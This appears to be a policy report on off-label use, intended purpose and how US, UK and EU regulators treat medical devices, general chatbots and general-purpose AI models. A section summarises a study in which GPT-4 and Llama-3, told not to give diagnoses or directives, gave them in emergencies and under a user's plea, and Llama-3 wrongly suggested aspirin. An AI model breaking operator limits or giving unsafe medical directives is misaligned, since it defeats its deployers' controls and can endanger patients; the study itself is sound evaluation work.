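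The government said it had used Caronia's statements only as evidence of the use he intended. The majority thought prosecutors had punished him for speaking, because they had relied on nothing else to establish his guilt and the trial judge had told jurors that sales representatives may not promote off-label uses. The court decided that the government could not justify such a restriction on truthful commercial speech. One judge dissented, saying the statements were ordinary evidence, and wondered whether any prosecution could still rely on a company's off-label promotion.

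*U.S. v. Facteau*, a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes the 2016 verdict as the government's first win over a free-speech defence in an off-label case after more than 15 years of losses. The trial judge told jurors they could not convict on truthful statements alone, but could treat such statements as evidence of intent. The First Circuit approved this instruction because the prosecutors had so much other evidence.

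A company that says only true things is therefore in a fairly strong legal position if no other evidence points to an unapproved use. The Stratus case was easier to prosecute because the device's pores suited the steroid but not the saline. Prosecutors would have much less evidence against the maker of a product that works equally well for many purposes, such as a general-purpose AI model.

FDA's 2025 guidance offers companies a safer way to tell doctors about off-label uses. A company may share published articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and similar sources, together with its own presentations of them. If the company follows the guidance's recommendations, FDA does not intend to treat such material, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. FDA will not infer a new intended use just because the company also knows that doctors are using the product that way.

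The research must be scientifically sound, and the company should say clearly that FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established that the device is safe and effective for it. The company should also list serious risks and cite sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. It should name any authors it paid, because reviews that FDA cites found that company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product.

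In the guidance, FDA also asks companies to keep this material separate from their advertising, and strongly recommends dividing the booth at trade shows. Acclarent divided its booth in 2008, but it did so between American and international staff, and then sent American surgeons to the international side. Under the guidance, staff on the scientific side would have had to disclose that FDA had not approved steroid delivery and, if they relied on a study, the study's limitations.

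The guidance is not binding, and companies cannot yet rely on it even though FDA calls it final. FDA has marked it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office decides on the paperwork it would require, and that notice was still in place in March 2026. In June 2026, FDA issued a revised draft of its separate advice on what makers may tell insurers and others who pay for treatment, according to *FDA updates manufacturer communications guidance to emphasize application to devices* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

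### How common and how harmful off-label use is

The best-known figures on off-label use cover drugs rather than devices. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 national survey in which US doctors recorded the drugs they recommended and the diagnosis for each. The study compared these records with the approved uses of 160 common drugs and found that about 21 percent of the recorded uses were off-label, or an estimated 150 million a year.

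They also checked the evidence for each use in a reference work on drugs and found that 73 percent of the off-label uses had little or no scientific support. Multiplying that by the share of uses that were off-label suggests that about 15 percent of all recorded uses were both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label share varied greatly between drugs. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often give for pain, it was 83 percent.

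Radley and colleagues measured how often doctors prescribed off-label but not what happened to the patients. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) studied patient outcomes in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*. They followed 46,021 patients of family doctors in Quebec, who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Doctors recorded electronically why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it if they did, so the researchers could tell which prescriptions were off-label and which drugs had caused a harmful reaction.

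For every 10,000 patients taking a drug for a month, there were 12.5 adverse events with approved uses and 19.7 with off-label uses. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found a 44 percent higher risk with off-label use. The increase was 54 percent for off-label uses without strong scientific evidence but only 10 percent for those with strong evidence, which is small enough to be due to chance.

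This study did not assign treatments at random, so patients who received off-label drugs may have been sicker in ways the records did not show. It would also have missed reactions that nobody recorded. Still, the results suggest that the strength of the evidence matters more than whether the use is on the label. A regulator can learn from a label whether the maker applied for a use and FDA accepted it. The label may lag well behind the research, especially for an old drug that nobody has a commercial reason to test again.

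Heart stents are small tubes that hold an artery open, and some release a drug to stop it from narrowing again. *Clinical Outcomes and Stent Thrombosis Following Off-label Use of Drug-Eluting Stents* (Win, Caldera and colleagues, 2007) covers 3,323 US patients who received drug-releasing stents. About 55 percent had at least one off-label feature, such as a blockage in a type of vessel the label did not include. Within a year, 17.5 percent of the off-label patients had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same vessel, compared with 8.9 percent of the others.

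Doctors tended to use stents off-label in patients with more difficult disease, so those figures may make off-label use look more dangerous than it was. A comparison with other treatments for the same kind of patient is more useful. Marroquin, Selzer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Bare-Metal and Drug-Eluting Stents for Off-Label Indications*, analysed the records of 6,551 patients who had received either plain metal or drug-releasing stents. About half of each group had received them for off-label uses. Among these off-label patients, those with drug-releasing stents had no significantly higher risk of death or heart attack after a year, after adjustment for other differences, and they needed fewer repeat procedures. The off-label device was probably a reasonable choice for many of them.

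### The professional as a safeguard

US law leaves these choices to doctors because a doctor can find out things that neither FDA nor the maker can. A surgeon can examine the patient, read the medical history, explain the risks and see the patient again if something goes wrong. The surgeon can also lose their licence or be sued for malpractice. The patient's record shows what the surgeon did and why, so researchers can later study many such decisions, as Eguale and colleagues did. If the patient is injured, the maker and FDA can learn through the reporting system about a use they could not observe directly.

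But a competent doctor may still draw the wrong conclusion from individual patients. The FDA gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many doctors believed that treating minor irregularities after a heart attack would help patients live longer. The drugs did correct the heartbeat, so the treatment appeared to be working, and no doctor could have learned otherwise from one patient's record. Then a controlled trial by the National Institutes of Health found that patients who took the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those who did not.

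Doctors may be even less able to judge devices that contain AI. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 of these, according to the Congressional Research Service, though apparently none that use generative AI as of June 2026. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a law review note, argues that clinicians may be unable to make a fully informed decision about using such a device off-label, partly because they cannot see how it produces its results. If a hospital examines children with software trained on adults' chest scans, a radiologist can look at the same scan and disagree with the result, but may not know that the software misses certain diseases more often in children. Someone who asks a general chatbot for medical advice may have no professional involved.

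### When a maker profits from a use it does not claim

The safeguard also assumes that doctors can get reasonably independent information. Acclarent supplied the device, the demonstrations, the sales talks and much of the practical training. The surgeons still made the final decision, and nothing in the verdict suggests that they acted improperly. But they relied heavily on a company that earned money each time they used the device for a purpose the company had not claimed.

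Acclarent did not need to see individual patients to profit from off-label use. It could count its sales, ask its representatives what surgeons were doing and adjust its marketing. The rule protecting a maker that merely knows about off-label use is reasonable if the maker is a bystander, but it requires prosecutors to show that the maker did more than know about the use. They had unusually good evidence against Acclarent, but the case still took years. FDA had the company's letter about off-label use in March 2010, the indictment came five years later, and the appeal ended more than 15 years after the first sales.

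The two fines were also modest compared with the sales, totaling $1.5 million, or less than 5 percent of the revenue from Stratus up to 2011. In July 2016 the Justice Department announced that Acclarent would pay a further $18 million to settle civil claims, which brought the total to about 58 percent of that revenue. The payments would be a larger share of profit, and the executives also went through years of litigation.

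The most serious consequence may be that research doesn't get done. FDA requires evidence for each intended use partly to give makers a reason to pay for trials. If a maker can sell a device for a profitable use while claiming a simpler one, it has little to gain from a trial, which could end that business by finding the treatment harmful or ineffective. Surgeons kept filling Stratus with Kenalog after the second study stopped, without a completed trial to show whether it helped.

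## General chatbots used for medical advice

Acclarent presented Stratus to FDA as a medical device, but most providers of general chatbots disclaim any medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude currently fall outside FDA's oversight. People still ask these chatbots about their health. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. That figure excludes questions about physical health, so the share who seek any health advice is probably higher.

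### When advice makes software a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include programs for hospital administration and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. They also include some "clinical decision support" software, which gives recommendations to health professionals, if the professional can independently review the reasons for each recommendation.

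In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read that last exception narrowly. A program that shows a doctor general treatment information can stay unregulated, but one that gives a specific diagnosis or directive is a device. A program for emergencies is also a device, because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning.

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written for an advisory meeting, FDA counts software that gives patients their own diagnosis or treatment recommendations among the devices it focuses on. This is sensible because patients are less able than doctors to spot a mistake. But software counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose, and FDA considers that general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models, typically have none. A company that builds a symptom checker on such a model has to deal with FDA, but the provider of a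 general chatbot that answers the same question usually does not.

A disclaimer alone does not determine a product's intended use, since FDA can also infer intent from the product's design, as it did with Stratus. But a general chatbot's design is weaker evidence of medical intent, because the same abilities let it discuss both chest pain and tax returns.

The FDA recently updated its guidance on decision support and wellness products, changes that the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory". Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the agency had let more digital tools count as wellness products but had not changed how it regulates software that is a device. Companies were already using the wellness category for generative AI. In 2024, for example, Dexcom added a feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses a user's readings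 and gives personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

### Two models with orders not to act as devices

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether language models would avoid device-like output when instructed to. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It was allowed to offer information to support a professional's judgement, but not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

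The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. They asked about preventive care for an imaginary patient, then about an emergency (a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose), and finally pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each set of requests five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. They then repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of final answers that would have made the software a device.

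| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Llama-3 also began a few of its preventive-care answers with device-like advice, then replaced the text with a refusal. Each figure is based on only 25 answers, so the gap between 80 and 68 percent is three answers and could easily be chance. The emergency results are clearer, since GPT-4 broke its instructions every time without being tricked into it, and the examples from FDA made no difference.

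Breaking the instructions was not necessarily harmful. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, and a bystander should follow some of them, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. But in their sample of answers, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a stroke, an allergic reaction and an overdose. Doctors normally rule out bleeding in the brain before they give aspirin for a stroke, and aspirin does not treat an allergic reaction or an overdose. The study measured whether answers were specific, which is what the legal test depends on, so a model that refused to mention naloxone would have scored better.

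Both models are more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. Newer models generally follow instructions better, but they can also give more detailed medical advice. The researchers tried only two wordings of the rules, whereas a company building a product could add a separate filter to check each answer. They also scored the answers against the 2022 guidance, which FDA has since relaxed somewhat. They tested a tool for doctors, so the results are weak evidence of how a consumer chatbot responds to a worried parent.

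The results still illustrate that a purpose written into a model's instructions may not limit what the model does, whatever its age. FDA had given two examples of this problem in 2024. A program that summarises a consultation might invent a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. An app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs is low-risk enough for FDA to leave alone, but a generative version might also recommend a different combination. In both cases the stated purpose would be unchanged, but the product would be doing something that FDA regulates.

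### Whether FDA has authorised a language model

On 25 June 2026 UpDoc, a California company, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Yet that September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

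FDA (2025), a clearance letter dated 23 December 2025, covers UpDoc, prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. Patients enter their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. According to the accompanying summary, UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

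FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later updates to keep the dosing "deterministic", meaning that the same readings always produce the same dose. UpDoc submitted software and usability tests but no clinical study. Neither the letter nor the decision summary mentions a language model, although both describe a "Conversation Service".

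The company and the government may therefore both be right. FDA uses "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and it may not be integral to UpDoc, whose patients can use a keypad instead of the chat. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, likewise describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. FDA seems to have cleared a device that contains a language model but does not rely on it for medical decisions. Because UpDoc gives the model almost no freedom, its intended use is easy to check, but it offers no precedent for a chatbot that answers any question.

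More ambitious products are coming. In March 2026 the FDA gave RecovryAI's generative application for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sales. The TEMPO pilot programme lets some companies collect data from patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

### FDA's questions about generative devices

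The November 2025 advisory meeting dealt with mental health, where products that legally count as medical devices can look much like those that don't. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) cited estimates of tens of thousands of mental health apps. The agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of them using AI, and acknowledged that users may not know the difference. Experts at the meeting asked for a clearer framework to separate devices from wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

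The FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor policy.

The paper classifies what a device does by how strongly it directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. As Innolitics recounts, FDA ranks advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high-risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat can move from general facts to telling someone what to do. It would also count sending every patient to the emergency department as a harm.

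Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. A device would undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then evaluation with real cases or trained actors, and further checks in use. One test would measure whether it stays within its scope when users try to manipulate it, and refusing too much would also count as a failure. This approach could suit language models better than approval for one narrow purpose at a time. Weissman and colleagues had also raised the idea of authorising "generalized" decision support, but warned that nobody knows how best to assess safety across such a broad range of uses.

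FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, as its clients would save money on trials. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is more doubtful, because FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and it may need new legal powers for the monitoring.

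The main gap in FDA's discussion paper is its unclear scope. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA does not explain how to tell whether a particular function is a device. A specialised app that advises people with chest pain could face demanding tests, while a general chatbot giving the same advice would face none. Covington also expects that formal policy could take months or years.

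### British delegates on wording and evidence

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tests ways of regulating medical AI in its AI Airlock programme. In February 2026 it brought together people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups to discuss language models and intended purpose. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not agency policy.

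British law, like American law, starts from what the manufacturer claims in its labels, instructions and advertising. Delegates thought that verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe" tend to imply a medical purpose, but that no word is conclusive. They felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is normally lifestyle advice, could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They also warned against names such as "Clinical Companion" for products that are not clinical.

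Nu, a health coach from the company Numan, currently counts as a wellness tool, but Numan wants it to explain users' blood test results. Delegates felt that Nu would approach the boundary of the wellness category once it interpreted a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. This test is helpful because a company knows when it has built such a feature, even if it never reads a conversation.

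The delegates were less convincing on the wording of answers. They thought "You have this disease" would probably make software a device but "You may have this disease" would not, since it leaves the decision to the user. They also said that simple disclaimers are insufficient and that classification should depend on a product's real functions and risks. But "may" is itself a small disclaimer, and a frightened person might act on either sentence. FDA's idea of judging an answer by its substance would be harder to evade.

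Delegates wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits, such as switching off diagnostic answers in tools not meant for clinical use. They saw that users who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general chatbot with no such limits, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would keep people from relying on untested answers and would help companies that sell regulated products. But someone who cannot get an appointment for three weeks would lose a source of information and might find nothing better.

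Delegates suggested checking whether a product keeps to its purpose by monitoring performance data and customer reviews for signs of other uses. Outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", since ordinary users may not notice when a product exceeds its scope. A company could also publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why its product is not a medical device and how it prevents the product from becoming one. MHRA could not enforce the statement, but outsiders could compare the stated safeguards with the product's behaviour, which they cannot do with a bare disclaimer.

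### Reasoning backwards from users and hazards

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose changing the order of steps in manufacturers' risk management. EU device law expects a manufacturer to define the intended use first, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor the product. They call this "forward-walking" and argue that it fails for language models, even those specialised for medicine.

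One example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients with suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. If a doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, the model answers, even though nobody has assessed the tool for that use. Further training may not solve this. Human reviewers can teach the model to avoid obviously false statements, but it may still attribute symptoms of pneumonia to a patient whose notes mention none. Each symptom would be medically plausible, so the mistake would be hard to catch.

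The manufacturer would work backwards, starting with what the model can do, who might use it and what could go wrong. It would then decide which questions the tool is suitable for, how doctors should phrase them, and which remaining risks are acceptable for each task. Errors that training cannot remove would need monitoring after release. In the lung example, the manufacturer would discover before release that doctors are likely to ask about abscesses, and could then test or block those answers. Onitiu and colleagues present this as an addition to the existing process, because the manufacturer still ends up with a defined use.

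A published reply accepts that language models blur the line between capabilities and intended uses, but notes that doctors have long used other devices off-label. It doubts that anyone could separate "reasonably foreseeable" uses from actual ones in a principled way, and warns that trying to predict every use could make the rules unworkable. It also argues that hospitals may sometimes be better placed than manufacturers to monitor a tool's performance, and that giving manufacturers more of this work would increase their influence over their own regulation.

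The objection is strong against a demand for a complete list of uses, but weaker against a demand for a shorter list of serious hazards. A manufacturer can foresee that someone will ask about an overdose without imagining every possible question. Onitiu and colleagues limit their proposal to models that a company has directed towards medicine, and add that the proposal would need better information from the companies that supply the underlying models. The provider of a general chatbot has no specific medical use to identify, but it could still assess the hazards.

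### How far the off-label comparison holds

The comparison works best when a doctor consults a chatbot about a patient, because the doctor can still reject a bad suggestion and remains responsible for the treatment. Patients who ask for themselves may have nobody to do either. Onitiu and colleagues observe that a model tends to follow the suspicion expressed in the question and can go wrong if the user leaves something out. A doctor who forgets a detail can check the patient's notes, but a patient may not know which details matter.

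Unlike a device used off-label, a general chatbot has no FDA-authorised use. A surgeon who puts a stent in an unusual place knows that FDA has reviewed how it performs elsewhere. The 2021 protection for makers who merely know about off-label use covers only lawfully marketed devices, so it may not protect chatbot providers. If FDA changed its position on chatbots, a provider's records of millions of health conversations might become evidence against it. That possibility gives providers a reason not to study those conversations, when a safety rule should encourage them to.

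Injuries are also less likely to come to light. The reporting duty for device makers does not cover a chatbot that is not a device. Someone who delays going to hospital because of a chatbot's answer may never mention the chatbot to the doctor, in which case the medical record will show only that the patient arrived late.

The provider of a hosted chatbot, however, can see much more of how its product is used than Acclarent could. It may have the patient's question, the exact advice and sometimes what happened next, as when a user writes that the tablets made things worse. It could also estimate how many people ask about a given drug, a kind of total that device reports may lack. But most users will not come back to report the outcome, and reading health conversations intrudes on privacy. The provider can see none of this if it keeps no logs or the model runs on someone else's computer.

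### What a disclaimer should shift

A provider can reasonably say that it has not tested its model for every medical purpose. If one question about a headache turned a chatbot into a medical device, the provider would have to seek clearance for a nearly unlimited range of uses or refuse to discuss health. Reason (2025) similarly argues that costly regulation of chatbots designed for mental health would harm people looking for help. The argument is stronger for general chatbots, whose makers have not chosen a medical market, than for products sold to people in distress.

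A disclaimer is also useful to businesses. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a general model has chosen the medical purpose, and the disclaimer warns it that the provider has not tested the model for medical use. FDA already expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate it. The maker may struggle to do this without knowing how the provider trained the model or when it will change, so FDA has suggested that providers could file this information confidentially. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency has asked what would persuade companies with "limited incentive to disclose". A provider that wants its customers to take responsibility should give them what they need to do so.

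Health care provider groups have asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups would like to avoid liability themselves, but they are right that a clinic cannot inspect a model's training. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

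A disclaimer should carry little weight when the provider's conduct contradicts it. A company that invites users to upload blood tests for a personal interpretation, or lets its chatbot call itself a therapist, has chosen a medical use even if its terms of service disclaim it. A disclaimer also should not excuse a provider from addressing dangers it can easily foresee. The provider can test how its model responds to signs of a stroke, an overdose or suicidal thoughts, and correct the failures, without promising that every answer about health is accurate. A law could require those tests of any widely used chatbot without classifying it as a medical device.

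The harder case is a chatbot that nobody has promoted for health but that tells someone to change their insulin dose. The provider did not seek out this use, but the user may be unable to check the advice, and a mistake could kill them. FDA's two scales would be a better guide here than the disclaimer. It is fair to hold users responsible for what they do with a general explanation of how insulin works, but the provider should have to either show that the model is reliable enough to give a specific dose or make it send the user to a clinician.

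## The EU AI Act's separate rules for uses and models

US medical device law largely doesn't cover general chatbots, because their providers claim no medical purpose for them. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had a similar gap in every field it covered. EU lawmakers filled the gap by adding a second set of duties, which apply to general-purpose models whatever people use them for.

### A proposal with no place for general-purpose models

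The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Like other EU product-safety laws, the proposal sorted products by intended purpose. It banned a few uses of AI, put heavy duties on others, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most alone. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that this draft did not include general-purpose models. These models have no single purpose to sort them by, since the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants.

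The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, tried to fix this in 2022 by proposing that general-purpose models meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity (Engler, 2022, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*). It adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (European Sources Online), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the chatbot's popularity surprised legislators. Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

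The compromise gave general-purpose models their own chapter. The Act distinguishes a model from a "system", the finished product that someone can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The rules on uses apply to systems and the new chapter applies to models, so a company such as OpenAI that provides both can have both kinds of duties.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

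The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition of intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Regulators look for that use in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. American prosecutors could use more kinds of evidence in the Stratus case, where they also relied on the device's design and the company's internal messages.

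"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and instructs recruiters to read each one. The company can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject the bottom half unread. It has to assess that risk even though its instructions forbid the practice.

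White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that businesses must guess whose intention counts and whether someone has to state it in advance. The first objection is weak because the definition names the provider. The second is stronger, for example when sales staff hint at a use that isn't in any brochure.

Foreseeable misuse affects what the provider of a high-risk system must do, but on the Act's wording it does not make a system high-risk. For example, the provider of a general chatbot can be almost certain that some managers will paste CVs into it, but that knowledge alone does not trigger the high-risk duties if the provider does not intend the chatbot for recruitment. In this respect the Act is closer to the FDA's rule on off-label use than to export control.

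### The high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary. AI in those products is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI either has a safety function or is itself the product.

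A system with an Annex III use can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for this exception because it performs a narrow procedural task, but software that profiles applicants cannot. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, choose suitable data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets these requirements. Providers of recruitment software do this assessment themselves, so a careless firm may approve a poor product, and outsiders may not notice until someone complains.

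### Duties on every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the Commission considers general-purpose. A model usually qualifies if the developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. About 33 H100 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, so the category includes many models far weaker than the leading ones.

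The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act itself, gives the providers of these models four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
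- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act relaxes the first two duties for some open-source models. A provider can fulfil all four from its own records, without knowing who uses the model or why. This limits what the duties can achieve, since a provider could document its model perfectly and still not know that a customer was using it to reject job applicants over 50.

### The systemic-risk threshold

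Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on a model. These risks include threats to public safety and fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model.

The EU presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. On the same assumptions, this would take about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology advances.

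The provider must then test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Reporting incidents requires some knowledge of what happens after release, though a provider may learn of an incident from a customer or a newspaper.

### One model in a hiring tool

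Suppose an American company used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model and sells access to it through an API. A small software firm in Lyon builds a program on the model that ranks job applications, and sells it under its own name to a Polish supermarket chain. Each company then has a different role under the Act:

| Company | Role | Main duties | What it is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document and test the model, reduce systemic risks, inform the Lyon firm | How it trained the model, and perhaps the text passing through its API |
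| Lyon firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Assess and document the hiring tool, test it for bias, design it for human oversight | What the tool is for and who buys it |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep logs, tell applicants about it | Who applied and whom it hired |

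This division makes sense for most problems. The Lyon firm can test whether the tool marks down people who took time off to raise children by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that respect. The American developer could run the same test on the model alone, but the results might change once the Lyon firm added its own instructions and scoring.

If the Lyon firm finds a bias, however, it may not be able to tell whether its own work or the model caused it. Article 25 therefore requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs. A small firm may have little influence over the terms of that agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish recommended contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

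Suppose the supermarket skips the Lyon firm, and its personnel department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The supermarket would then have all the duties in the Lyon firm's row as well as its own. The chatbot's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, though its duties for the underlying model would continue.

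CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's policy forbids it. It quotes Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company might become a provider without realising it. That could easily happen in a company with hundreds of branches, where head office does not know what each manager does with a chatbot. But the employer can ask its managers what they are doing much more easily than Microsoft can work out why someone pasted in a CV.

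### When the provider has excluded the use

The original provider normally has to help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing.

The chatbot's provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms forbid high-risk uses, the supermarket would still have all the duties of a provider, but this provision would give it no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. It would have to stop using the chatbot for hiring or find a supplier that permits that use.

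The exclusion is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot used on job applications. But it also lets providers avoid answering technical questions from thousands of customers by adding one sentence to their terms of service. If most providers add that sentence, employers who want to use AI for hiring will depend on the few that don't. That might be good if those few compete on how well they support such uses.

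The exclusion, like a medical disclaimer, should count for little if the provider's conduct contradicts it. If a company's terms forbid using its model for hiring but its website offers a "CV screening" template, the template is evidence that the company intends that use.

The exclusion is in the paragraph about changing the purpose of an existing system and does not mention the separate duty to make a written agreement, which applies when the Lyon firm builds its own product on a model. In practice the result may be similar, because a developer that does not want its model in hiring tools can refuse to sign. The developer must still meet its duties for the model itself, including the systemic-risk duties, and cannot transfer them to the supermarket by contract.

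### When changing a model makes a new provider

The Lyon firm might also fine-tune the model on old job applications. The tool's purpose already makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, but the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly.

According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It presumes one if the modifier uses more than a third as much computation as the developer used to train the original. For the American model, that threshold is 10^25 operations. If the Lyon firm fine-tuned a version with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of applications, it would need about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a forty-thousandth of the threshold, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

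Few companies will cross this line, as the European Commission intended. A spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and should not face undue burdens for small changes, as reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do cross the line need only document what they changed. The original provider may still have to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

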